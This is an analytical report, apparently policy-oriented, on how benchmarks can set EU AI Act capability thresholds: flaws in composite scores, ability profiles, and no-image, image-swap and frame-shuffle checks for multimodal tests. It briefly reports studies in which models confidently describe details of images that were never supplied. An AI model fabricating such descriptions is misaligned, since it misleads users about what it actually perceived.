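Correcting two of R1's scores raises it by three points on the scale, but it remains below GPT-4o because the faulty maths and programming results are still included. A maths score of about 55 per cent would close the gap, even with the programming score unchanged. R1 could almost certainly reach that, because Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, cite a result of 79.8 per cent for R1 on AIME, a demanding American maths competition.

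Under the tiered procedure, R1's score of 49.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro would have excluded it at the first tier, before the formula was applied. Nobody would have had to run the other tests that might have exposed the problem. With the two repaired scores, R1 passes the first tier, but its maths score of 26.5 per cent is below the second tier's maths mark. The study's wording is unclear on whether a model fails that tier by missing one of the two marks or only by missing both.

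A simple comparison with random guessing would have pointed to a problem. GPQA-diamond has four answer choices per question, so guessing scores about 25 per cent, but R1 scored 7 per cent. A score that far below chance usually means that the software can't read the model's answers. QwQ-32B-Preview, another model trained to reason at length, scored 2.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro, where guessing scores about 10 per cent. Llama-2-13b scored zero on three of the four tests.

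Scores can also be suspiciously high. Llama-2-7b is listed at 73.3 per cent on MATH-level-5, slightly above o1-preview, but only 8.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated a few missing results from the rest of the table, and the MATH-level-5 score may be one of those estimates.

### Why the robustness tests missed it

Hobbhahn and colleagues used Kendall's tau to test how stable their ranking was. Tau compares two rankings by taking the share of all model pairs that both put in the same order and subtracting the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

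They first added random noise to every score. Tau was 0.97 when the noise had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and 0.91 at 5 points. For 10 points they print two values, 0.72 and 0.82. They then removed benchmarks, and tau was between 0.91 and 0.93 when they removed one at a time and between 0.80 and 0.88 when they removed two at a time. When they removed 20 of the 33 models at random, tau averaged 0.98, and even with 30 removed it averaged 0.81.

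Thirty-three models make 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.97 means only nine pairs switched order. Hobbhahn and colleagues concluded that the method was robust enough for practical purposes, but called the analysis preliminary.

These tests take the scores in the table as given, so they can't show whether those scores are right. Random noise raises some results and lowers others, but a token limit lowers all of R1's results, and by far more than 10 points. Removing a benchmark doesn't help, because R1 did badly on all four. Removing other models may change the weights but not R1's own results.

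Kendall's tau can also stay high when one model is seriously misranked. If a proper test moved R1 from thirty-first place to second, it would overtake 29 models, changing 29 pairs and giving a tau of 0.89 against the original ranking. That is nearly as high as the values for removing one benchmark, yet a leading model would have crossed the legal threshold. A regulator cares most about models near the threshold, but tau counts a swap between two models far below it equally.

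Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about leaderboards in general in *AI Cartography*. They studied more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and argue that combined scores contain substantial noise from unmeasured sources. It is therefore unclear when a higher rank reflects a real difference in ability and when it reflects how testers ran the evaluation.

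### What one number leaves out

In the example of Hobbhahn and colleagues, the first component explains 69 per cent of the variance between models after the adjustment for spread, the second 18 per cent and the third 6 per cent. Some of the variance that the first component misses probably comes from faulty runs. For instance, no single scale of ability can describe the results of QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 80.5 per cent on HumanEval but less than 3 per cent on each of the other tests.

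But the later components also reflect real differences between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the same technique to a larger and more varied set of benchmarks, including tests of agents and of vision. The first component gave every major benchmark a positive weight and accounted for about half the variance. To see whether any others were meaningful, Epoch AI compared them with components from random data of the same shape, and only the second stood out, by a small margin.

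That second component gave high weights to tests in which a model does office work or operates a computer, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Two models could therefore have the same general score while one is better at long tasks on a computer and the other is better at understanding video. The EU's high-impact score would be the same for both, although the Commission must consider autonomy and tools under Annex XIII.

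Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one component accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. One deep ability may underlie success on many different tasks, so that improving it improves results everywhere. Or many separate abilities may rise together because developers pay to improve them all. Today's scores would look much the same under either explanation. The second component is modest evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's focus on agents that write software had not made its models exceptional at advanced maths.

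A regulator needs to know which explanation is right. Four text benchmarks can stand in for untested tasks if a single ability lies behind the scores. But if developers improve each ability separately, a company could build a model that is outstanding in an untested field and ordinary in the four tested ones.

The best evidence for a single score is that benchmarks usually rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (1 would mean identical rankings). The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, such as maths and coding. This agreement motivates the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one general scale. But Epoch AI warns that comparing models of very different ages raises the correlations, because almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. A legal threshold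 has to separate models of about the same age, and benchmarks agree less on those.

The ADeLe Team, which developed the rating procedure in the second study, makes the more fundamental objection that principal component analysis finds only abilities that differ between the models in the table. If nearly all models of one generation have an ability, or nearly all lack it, the analysis won't detect it. For example, if all leading models became equally good at persuading people, persuasion would barely affect the first component, however much it mattered for public safety.

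Adding new models can change the result too. ADeLe Team points out that earlier researchers found three underlying abilities in one set of models and only one in another, while Epoch AI found two. The group is promoting a rival method, but the results do conflict. A regulator could keep the score stable by fixing the weights between six-monthly updates, as Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, but the score would still describe how models differed in one particular table.

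### Rating the questions

Zhou and colleagues start from the questions rather than from differences between models. Their ADeLe battery (Annotated Demand Levels, described in the previous section) contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of natural science. Each rubric uses a scale from 0, where the question doesn't need the ability, to "5+", for level 5 and above.

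In a classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look requires understanding that she doesn't know Anne moved it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Rating 16,000 questions by hand on 18 scales would take too long, so the researchers had GPT-4o do it. For a sample of the questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people had agreed on. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, but it rated the questions, not its own answers.

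To measure an ability, a tester groups the questions by how much of that ability they demand and discards those that demand more of something else. Otherwise, a model might fail an easy maths question because it didn't know an obscure scientific term. The tester then plots the model's success rate at each level of demand and fits a curve. The model's ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

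Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science. This means it correctly answers about half the questions at difficulty level 4.3, with a higher success rate on easier questions and a lower one on harder questions. Its average on the 3,785 questions used was 62 per cent. If a tester repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the average would fall below 40 per cent, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level wouldn't change. A fixed threshold needs a measure that stays stable in this way when the mix of questions changes.

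Separate scales also record difficulty that has little to do with ability. A question that asks for ten simple sums and gives credit only if all ten are right is harder than a single sum, but it requires no more mathematical skill. ADeLe counts the extra work as "volume".

A profile can also explain a result. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities, and a task requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, even though its third is higher than the task requires. An average over all four abilities would not show this.

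The ratings also show that benchmarks can measure different abilities from those they claim to. ADeLe Team compared a list of the abilities that each benchmark's designers claimed to measure with a list of those that its questions did measure. For MMLU-Pro, which would come first in the EU's tiered procedure, only 17 per cent of the abilities on either list were on both, and for nine of the 14 benchmarks compared, none were. The rubrics set a demanding standard, because a benchmark has to include questions at a range of levels for each ability, but MMLU-Pro is still a much less straightforward measure of general knowledge than its reputation suggests.

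### From a profile to a verdict

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a Joint Research Centre study by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), adapts this procedure to the EU's entry test. It keeps four of the 14 domains that earlier researchers had drawn up with AI in mind: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. It leaves out planning, navigation, social understanding, and visual and auditory processing. Burden and colleagues regard the four domains as a minimum and accept that others might choose differently.

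To reach a single verdict, the regulator can average the domain scores and compare the result with a threshold, or mark each domain as a pass or fail and require a certain number of passes.

If a hypothetical model scores 5, 5, 5 and 1 and the threshold is 4.0, it qualifies on the ordinary average, which is exactly 4.0. The geometric mean (the fourth root of the scores' product) is 3.3, and the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more, is 2.5, so the model falls short on both. It qualifies if the rule requires three of the four scores to reach the threshold, but not if it requires all four.

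The type of average hardly mattered for the 15 language models in the study, because none had a profile that uneven. GPT-4o's three averages, for example, were 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84. Burden and colleagues therefore consider the ordinary average reasonable. They also suggest three passes out of four as one possible rule, since even very good models have occasional weak spots.

The threshold mattered far more. Burden and colleagues don't prescribe one, but they say that 4.0 seems to capture the models people would intuitively call general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o scores only 3.90 in their own table. The models that reach 4.0 are o1, o1-mini and two small models that DeepSeek made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs). One of these has only 14 billion parameters. A threshold of 3.75 would include GPT-4o but still exclude Llama-3.1-405B,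 which averages 3.73.

Either figure is hard to reconcile with the Act. Under Recital 98, which the study quotes, models count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. The smallest Llama model in the study has about one billion and an average score of 1.61, so a threshold that followed the recital would have to be well below the range of 3 to 4 that Burden and colleagues mainly examined. That range is better suited to a law about unusually capable models than to an entry test meant to include ordinary ones.

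The numbers on the scale are also not yet tied to human performance. Burden and colleagues want to calibrate it so that, for example, only one person in 1,000 could solve a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 4. That is an unusually high standard for doing a task "competently". Calibrating the top of the scale would be difficult, because testers would need about 100,000 people to find one who could solve a question at level 5. Burden and colleagues suggest testing people on easier questions and extrapolating, or recruiting experts for the hardest ones. The scores in their table were produced without this calibration.

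### One score or a profile

The two methods give very different impressions of DeepSeek's work. R1 ranks third from the bottom in the first study, while two small models trained on its outputs beat GPT-4o in the second. The faulty test run explains R1's result. The same kind of error would lower a model's ability scores in the second method too, if the model kept running out of tokens before answering. But the model's curves might look odd enough to make someone check, since it would fail questions that demand very little.

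The stronger argument for profiles is that they help predict how a model will perform. Recital 111 calls for "strong predictors", and the ADeLe researchers tested how well their ratings could predict a model's success on individual questions. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Burden and colleagues write that ADeLe routinely reaches 0.85 or more. ADeLe Team later published slightly lower results, in which the predictor reaches that level for five of the 15 models on familiar kinds of task. On unfamiliar tasks it does so only for GPT-4o, and scores for the other models range from 0.73 to 0.84. These scores are still high enough to be useful, and Hobbhahn and colleagues report no comparable test for their formula.

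The single score costs less to produce because developers already run most of these benchmarks, and it is easier to check because anyone can reproduce the verdict with a calculator. It also suits a relative threshold such as the EU's, while a profile is more useful for a hazard-based threshold, which depends on particular skills. A profile loses much of its advantage if the regulator averages it into one number.

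ADeLe's first version is also becoming outdated. Its rubrics don't distinguish between levels above 5, and o1 already averaged 5.33, so o1's score depends on extending the curve past the hardest questions. The ADeLe team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since, and has invited others to help build new versions.

Neither method also includes a test that requires a model to process images, speech or video itself. Some MLE-bench tasks in the basket of Hobbhahn and colleagues involve image or sound files, but the model can handle them by writing code that trains another program. Burden and colleagues want testers to match the test to the model's modality, and would let a multimodal model qualify on its strongest one. But the battery they recommend contains only text, and Zhou and colleagues dropped auditory processing from its scales. A regulator that wanted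 the separate thresholds for each modality that Annex XIII mentions would have to find image, speech and video benchmarks elsewhere.

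## Checking that a multimodal benchmark needs the image, sound or video

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) soon became the standard benchmark for images. It contains about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, with pictures such as charts, maps and chemical structures. A score of 70 per cent is much weaker evidence that a model understands pictures if the same model gets 50 per cent without them, and later studies found similar results.

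### How a model can answer without looking

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested text-only language models on MMMU questions. One question, paired with a cartoon, asks which group gave the Grange its strongest support. The Grange was a nineteenth-century American farmers' organisation, so Llama-3-70B chose "Western farmers" without the cartoon. Another question asks for the five stages of a virus infecting a bacterium, as labelled in a figure. Only one of the four options lists the stages in their usual biological order, and Llama-3-70B picked it after writing that it couldn't see the figure.

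A model may also have memorised a question and its answer. With video, a single frame may be enough to answer a question. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples from VideoMME, a widely used set of 2,700 questions about videos. One asks in which event the oldest individual Olympic swimming champion in the video won gold, which a model may already know. Another asks what speed a car's dashboard shows, which a model can answer from one frame. Only the third, which asks in what order a craft video introduces five topics, requires following the video from start to finish.

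### Withholding the image

The simplest check is the no-image baseline. The tester withholds the images, leaves everything else the same and records the score. The gain from the image is then

(full score − no-image score) ÷ (100 − no-image score)

A model that scores 50 per cent without images and 70 per cent with them has gained 20 of the 50 points still available, so its gain from the images is 40 per cent. If it had scored 20 per cent without images and the same 70 per cent with them, it would have gained 50 of 80 available points, or 62.5 per cent. A model that guesses at random scores the same with and without images, so its gain is zero.

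The formula assumes that a model keeps every correct answer it could give from the text alone. It sometimes loses one because the image confuses it or because the earlier answer was a lucky guess. Suppose our model, once it sees the images, gets only 90 per cent of the questions it solved from the text right. Those questions then contribute 45 points to its score of 70, and the other 25 points come from the half of the test that it failed without images. It therefore solved 50 per cent of that half, rather than the 40 per cent the formula gives. Testers can calculate this percentage directly if they keep the answers to individual questions.

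In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a no-image baseline on two sets of medical questions, NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short description of a patient with images such as X-rays or skin photographs. The table shows the formula applied to some of their results.

| Model | NEJM, with and without images | Gain | JAMA, with and without images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
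| GPT-5 | 80.9 and 67.6 | 41% | 86.6 and 82.9 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 and 65.0 | 43% | 84.8 and 74.9 | 40% |
| o4-mini | 75.9 and 66.5 | 28% | 80.5 and 78.4 | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 and 37.3 | 47% | 69.9 and 68.9 | 3% |

If a regulator set a threshold for image capability at 80 per cent on JAMA, GPT-5 would cross it without the images. With the images, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have similar scores, but the images raise Gemini's score by nearly twice as much.

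GPT-4o has the highest gain on NEJM, but this is probably misleading. Gu and colleagues identified 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-4o scored 3.4 per cent on these without images, far below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, because it often refused to answer. Refusing is sensible, but it lowers the baseline and makes the gain look larger. GPT-5 answered and scored 37.7 per cent, against 66.3 per cent with the images. Expert judgement is therefore not enough to establish that a question needs its image.

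Whether a model refuses to answer when an image is missing depends partly on the questions and the prompt. *Seeing Is Solving* reports results for six models on 376 maths problems that can't be solved without the figure. When the figure was missing, the models overwhelmingly refused to answer, and they were rarely right by chance. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found nearly the opposite when they asked leading models 200 questions about images that didn't exist, without mentioning that anything was missing. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. These descriptions read just like those of real images, so a model's explanation of its answer is no evidence that it used an image.

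Asadi and colleagues also found that a common way of running the baseline understates how well a model can score without the image. Testers often tell the model that there is no image and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse with that instruction on all three benchmarks they compared. On MMMU-Pro, a harder successor to MMMU, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues suspect that a model that answers as if it had an image draws on patterns that it doesn't use when it is told to guess. They haven't confirmed this, but a tester can run the baseline both ways and use the higher score.

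Across six image and video benchmarks, the four models in the main comparison kept an average of 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without the images. This ratio overstates the problem, because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 48 per cent without images and 76 per cent with them. It kept 63 per cent of its accuracy without images, but adding them still closed 54 per cent of the gap between its image-free score and a perfect score. Gemini 3 Pro went from 45 to 81 per cent, closing 66 per cent of the gap. These models use images, though less than their full scores suggest.

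### When text clues are a skill, and when they aren't

Working out an answer from the text can be legitimate. A doctor who reads that a patient has a fever and a productive cough will suspect pneumonia before seeing the X-ray. If the threshold concerns general capability, it seems fair to give a model credit for the same reasoning. Asadi and colleagues reply that the designers built these benchmarks to measure visual understanding, and that a model should ask for a missing image instead of inventing one. That reply is convincing for a threshold about images, but much less so for one about general capability.

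Some clues are also useless outside the test. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish knowledge that a model brings to a benchmark from patterns in the benchmark itself. Knowing how a virus infects a bacterium is useful outside a benchmark. But in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, more than half the counting questions have the answer "2", and knowing that helps only with VSI-Bench.

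An ordinary no-image baseline measures what a model can already answer from text, but not what it could learn from patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers. To measure that, Brown and colleagues split a benchmark's questions into five parts. They train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four parts and test it on the fifth, then repeat this for each part. Because the model never sees the images or trains on the questions it is tested on, a higher score after training means that the questions share patterns that give answers away.

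On VSI-Bench, the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7. On CV-Bench, an image benchmark that also uses template-based questions, it rose from 47.3 to 60.3. On MMMU it hardly changed, going from 34.2 to 33.6. GPT-4o could nonetheless answer 52.3 per cent of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without images, probably mostly from knowledge.

A developer can exploit such patterns without having the test questions. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions generated from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Anyone who saw only the score with video would have thought the model had become much better at understanding space. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a large chest X-ray benchmark. On questions held back for testing, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists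 by more than 10 per cent on average.

### Removing the questions that text solves

Testers can remove the questions that a model can answer without images. Yue, Zheng and colleagues did this to make MMMU-Pro. They gave each MMMU question to four text-only models, ten times each, and dropped it if at least three of the models got it right more than half the time. They then drew 60 of the remaining questions per subject. Experts raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten and removed another 70 questions, which left 1,730. The extra options alone lowered GPT-4o's score from 64.7 to 54.0 per cent.

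Such a filter removes only the questions that models could solve at the time. About a year after MMMU-Pro appeared, GPT-5.1 scored 48 per cent without images on questions that had already passed the filter. Guessing would give about 25 per cent in the four-option format that Asadi and colleagues describe.

A stricter proposed filter, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, it left 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, it left 240 of 1,042, and the models' scores fell from 61–69 per cent to 15–23 per cent. Guessing would score about 20 per cent, because the questions have five options.

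The models may still be able to read microscope images. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, of the questions. B-Clean would therefore remove about half of a benchmark even if every question needed its image. The questions it keeps are also unusually hard, since all three models got them wrong without the image, sometimes because the text pointed to the wrong answer.

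Asadi and colleagues say that scores on a cleaned benchmark only allow comparisons among the models used to clean it. Even those comparisons can be fragile, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 on the cleaned MMMU-Pro by about five questions (68.2 to 67.1 per cent). Cleaning with a fourth model would remove more questions and change every model's score, so a regulator couldn't attach a fixed legal threshold to the scores.

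Removing questions can also make a test unrepresentative. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to cut 54 per cent of the questions in VSI-Bench. Their specially trained video model's score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with the video fell only from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it unchanged on average. The rules had clearly found questions the model could answer from text alone, but they had also removed 86 per cent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2 per cent of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the shorter version as a separate test, not as a replacement.

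Keeping the whole benchmark and reporting the gain avoids this problem. By the formula above, the same video model gains 22 per cent from the video on the full VSI-Bench and 25 per cent on the shortened version, so removing more than half the questions hardly changes the conclusion.

### Swapping in a different image

Withholding an image shows what a model can do without it, but not whether the model uses the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats a comparison of the answers given with and without the image as only indirect evidence. A more direct test keeps the question and options but replaces the image with one that makes a different option correct. A model that uses the image should change its answer.

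Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 NEJM questions so that the original answers became wrong. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8 to 47.5 per cent. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar pairings of images and answers, though they accept that some of the new images may have been harder to read. However, GPT-5 must still have responded to many of the new images, because a model that ignored them would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero.

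Gu and colleagues also took the 175 questions that need an image and replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without images, GPT-5's score fell from 37.7 to 20 per cent, which is what guessing would give, so its earlier success must have depended on the original options. With images, its score rose from 66.3 to 90.9 per cent, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out when a model has the image.

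The same idea can help to detect memorised answers. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests published in April 2026, Anthropic reported finding most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, in its training data. It then altered 100 questions or charts so that the correct answer changed, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. A model that had only memorised the answers would do worse on the altered version. Claude Mythos Preview and two competitors all did better on it, so memorisation probably contributed little to their scores. However, Anthropic was testing its own model on a sample it chose itself.

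### Putting the question inside the image

For MMMU-Pro, Yue, Zheng and colleagues also turned every question into a screenshot or photograph, with varied fonts and backgrounds. The model receives no typed text, so it has to read the question from the image. GPT-4o scored 54.0 per cent on the typed ten-option version and 49.7 per cent on the image version. VILA-1.5-40B, an open model, fell from 35.9 to 14.1 per cent, just above the 12.4 per cent expected from guessing.

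Putting the question and its chart or cartoon in one photograph doesn't ensure that a model uses the chart or cartoon, because the model can read the question in the photograph and answer it from the wording. Yue, Zheng and colleagues found that most of the models could copy out the text accurately. The photographed version therefore needs a baseline in which the tester covers the figure but leaves the question visible. Without that baseline, a high score may reflect only the model's ability to read text.

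The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the typed ten-option version and the photographed version, which gives GPT-4o about 52 per cent. The leaderboard *MMMU Pro* (2026), run by the model-testing company Vals AI, uses the easier four-option format, in which GPT-4o gets 62 to 64 per cent depending on the version. Claude Fable 5.1 led the leaderboard with 90.64 per cent on 1 September 2026, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models because the benchmark no longer distinguishes between the best ones. Vals AI notes that the leading models score slightly higher than the best human experts, who got 88.6 per cent, but those experts took the original MMMU. The leaderboard does not list scores without images.

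Anthropic left MMMU-Pro out of its system card because it found a large share of the images in its training data. Only a few of the questions were easy to alter as it had altered CharXiv, and it thought testing those alone would give biased results. It reported CharXiv and three other visual benchmarks instead. One of them, ScreenSpot-Pro, requires a model to locate a button or menu item that on average covers less than 0.1 per cent of a screenshot. A model that can't see the screen has almost no chance of guessing the right place, so tasks like this largely avoid the problem.

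### Video and sound

Video needs more than one baseline, because a model may use the pictures without following what happens. *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (2022) had already shown that a model trained on single frames could do surprisingly well on video tasks. In *Lost in Time* (2024), which audits the benchmark MVBench, the video model Tarsier-34B has these scores:

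| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Text only | 47.6 |
| One image | 71.3 |
| Frames in random order | 78.5 |
| Frames in the right order | 79.0 |

The video added 31.4 points to the text-only score. A single image accounted for 23.7 of them, and showing the frames in the right order accounted for only half a point. A threshold based on these scores would mostly measure how well a model understands still images. *What Happens When* (2025) reports a similar pattern on nine video benchmarks, where models kept more than 82 per cent of their accuracy after the researchers shuffled the frames.

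Feng and colleagues used these checks to sort questions into four groups. A question counts as answerable from text if both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer it correctly without the video. It tests what is in the frames if both models answer correctly with the frames in order and after two random shuffles. It tests the order of events if either model is right with the frames in order but wrong after shuffling. The fourth group holds everything else, including questions that need the soundtrack or are too hard for both models. A regulator could use this method to set a video threshold only on the questions that test order, although the sorting would again depend on the models used.

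For sound, the tester can replace the recording with noise. The model still receives an audio file, so a missing input can't trigger a refusal. *MMAU* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of speech, music and other sounds, used this check on several models. Two of them, MuLLaMa and SALMONN, scored almost the same with noise as with the real recordings, while others scored much lower with noise.

*MMAU-Pro* (2025) describes a harder successor to MMAU, on which text-only models scored between 16 and 30 per cent. Its designers conclude that nobody can solve it from language alone. The evidence that it improves on MMAU is mixed, because one small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, scored nearly as high on MMAU-Pro (27.6 per cent) as on MMAU (28.9 per cent). Larger models may also find clues that small ones miss. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) describes a more careful design, which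 compares each of eight audio models with the text-only model it was built on, using the same questions.

### What to require beside the score

A regulator that accepts an image, audio or video score should also ask the provider for:

- the score without the image, sound or video, from the same model and software, run once without comment and once with an instruction to guess
- the number of refusals in each run
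- the gain over the higher of the two baseline scores
- the answers to individual questions, so that others can check the calculation
- for video, the scores with a single frame and with shuffled frames

These checks take little compute. The baseline uses the same questions with less input, and Brown and colleagues needed about 36 minutes on one chip to train and test their text-only model on all of VSI-Bench. Keeping the settings identical can be harder. Asadi and colleagues had to lower GPT-5's reasoning effort for the runs without images, because at the highest setting it sometimes kept generating text until it hit the token limit. The provider should report any change like this.

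The regulator should run the swap test itself, with images it has never published, because a provider could train its model on published ones.

A low gain shouldn't exempt a model from rules about general capability. GPT-5 gained only 22 per cent from the images on JAMA because it could already answer most of the questions without them, and a model that knows that much medicine may well deserve the label "highly capable". When a threshold is specifically about images, sound or video, as Annex XIII of the AI Act envisages, the regulator should require a minimum gain as well as a minimum score.

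## Setting thresholds for text, image, speech and video

A regulator that asks for text, image and speech scores will often get three different impressions of the same model, and must then decide which one counts. This is hard partly because a gap between two scores can come from the form of the question, from the test, or from comparing two different models.

### The same problem in writing and in a picture

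Some fields can represent the same thing as a picture or as text. Chess players can draw a board or write the position as a line of letters and numbers, and chemists can draw a molecule or type it as a string called SMILES. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,200 multiple-choice questions from chess, chemistry, music and graph theory (the study of points joined by lines), each of which a model can answer from the text alone or from the picture alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the 21 models, where guessing would score 25%.

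| Field | GPT-5: text, picture, both | Claude Opus 4.1: text, picture, both |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0, 74.6, 73.4 | 80.6, 71.8, 79.4 |
| Chemistry | 91.0, 75.8, 93.3 | 94.5, 85.1, 94.6 |
| Music | 80.6, 34.3, 76.4 | 58.1, 34.8, 58.0 |
| Graph theory | 79.1, 68.4, 99.9 | 97.4, 39.4, 93.6 |
| All | 80.4, 63.2, 85.7 | 82.7, 57.8, 81.4 |

GPT-5 scores 17 points lower with images overall, 46 points lower in music, and slightly higher in chess. A regulator that tested image ability only with chessboards would therefore conclude that GPT-5 had no weakness with images.

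GPT-5 also often solves a problem in one form and fails it in the other. It chose the same option for both forms of a question 62.7 per cent of the time. If its two sets of answers were unrelated, the figure would be only about 10 points lower, at 53 per cent. It would be right in both forms 51 per cent of the time (the product of its two scores, 0.804 × 0.632) and would pick the same wrong option another 2 per cent of the time.

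Tang and colleagues found that open models split SMILES strings, which represent molecules as text, into meaningless pieces. This may explain why text has less of an advantage in chemistry. In images of graphs, the models often made mistakes where lines crossed, because they process an image in patches and a patch can end near the crossing.

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models, including versions of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6, on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It replaced words such as "cards" and "gas tank" with pictures, an average of four or five per question. Every model scored lower with the pictures. The average loss was 19.6 points; Gemini 3 Flash lost 4.2 and InternVL2-8B lost 47.4. Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5.

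Hua and colleagues tested whether the longer input caused the drop in accuracy by restoring the words and adding blank white images. Accuracy stayed within one point of the original. Pictures of the written words lowered accuracy much less than natural images did. Most of the loss therefore comes from recognising what a picture shows.

Unclear pictures may explain part of the drop in scores. Two people who tried to identify the intended concepts were right 92 and 89 per cent of the time. At that rate, a person would misread at least one picture in nearly 40 per cent of the questions, although the surrounding sentence would often help. The researchers also kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly as text, which probably inflates the text scores. But Gemini 3 Flash's score fell so little with pictures that most of them must be readable in context.

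For the eight models that appear in both studies, accuracy is strongly correlated across the two benchmarks (0.81 for text and 0.91 for pictures), but the gap between text and picture accuracy is not (−0.03). Eight models is a small sample, but this is a reason not to set an image threshold by subtracting a fixed amount from the text threshold.

### The same problem read aloud

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 voice systems on *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (VERA), a benchmark of 2,931 questions adapted from five text benchmarks. In competition maths, GPT-5 scored 74.8 per cent in text, while OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime scored 6.1 per cent.

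| System | Maths | Factual questions | Average of five subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 74.8 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o, text | 10.4 | 37.5 | 16.5 |
| GPT-realtime, voice | 6.1 | 27.4 | 11.3 |
| LiveAnswer, voice | 59.1 | 31.0 | 27.0 |

GPT-4o, in the second row, helps separate the effect of speech from that of reasoning, because *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a later test of voice agents, treats it as the language model underneath GPT-realtime. GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before it answers, and it scores only 10.4 per cent in maths when tested in text. So of the 69 points between GPT-5 and GPT-realtime in maths, about 64 reflect the difference between a reasoning model and one that answers at once, and only about four reflect the difference between text and speech. On factual questions, where long reasoning helps less, about half of the gap is between GPT-4o and GPT-realtime.

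Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they compared different commercial systems and can't isolate the effect of modality. They chose GPT-5 as the baseline because a voice model given typed questions would still be built for speed. They think speed is the underlying problem, since a live system has to start talking almost immediately and can't take back what it has said. The 6.1 per cent result is fair for a threshold about a voice product, but it is a poor guide to what OpenAI's models can do with a spoken question if they have time.

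LiveAnswer, a system the researchers built, shows how much time matters. It transcribes the question, passes it to GPT-5 and uses a second model to turn the reasoning into speech. It scored 59.1 per cent in maths but took an average of 10.5 seconds to start answering.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging a product or changing a flight. GPT-5 completed 85 per cent of them in text. On simulated phone calls with clear speech, voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31, 49 and 51 per cent respectively. But GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason at length, completed 54 per cent, only three points more than xAI's agent.

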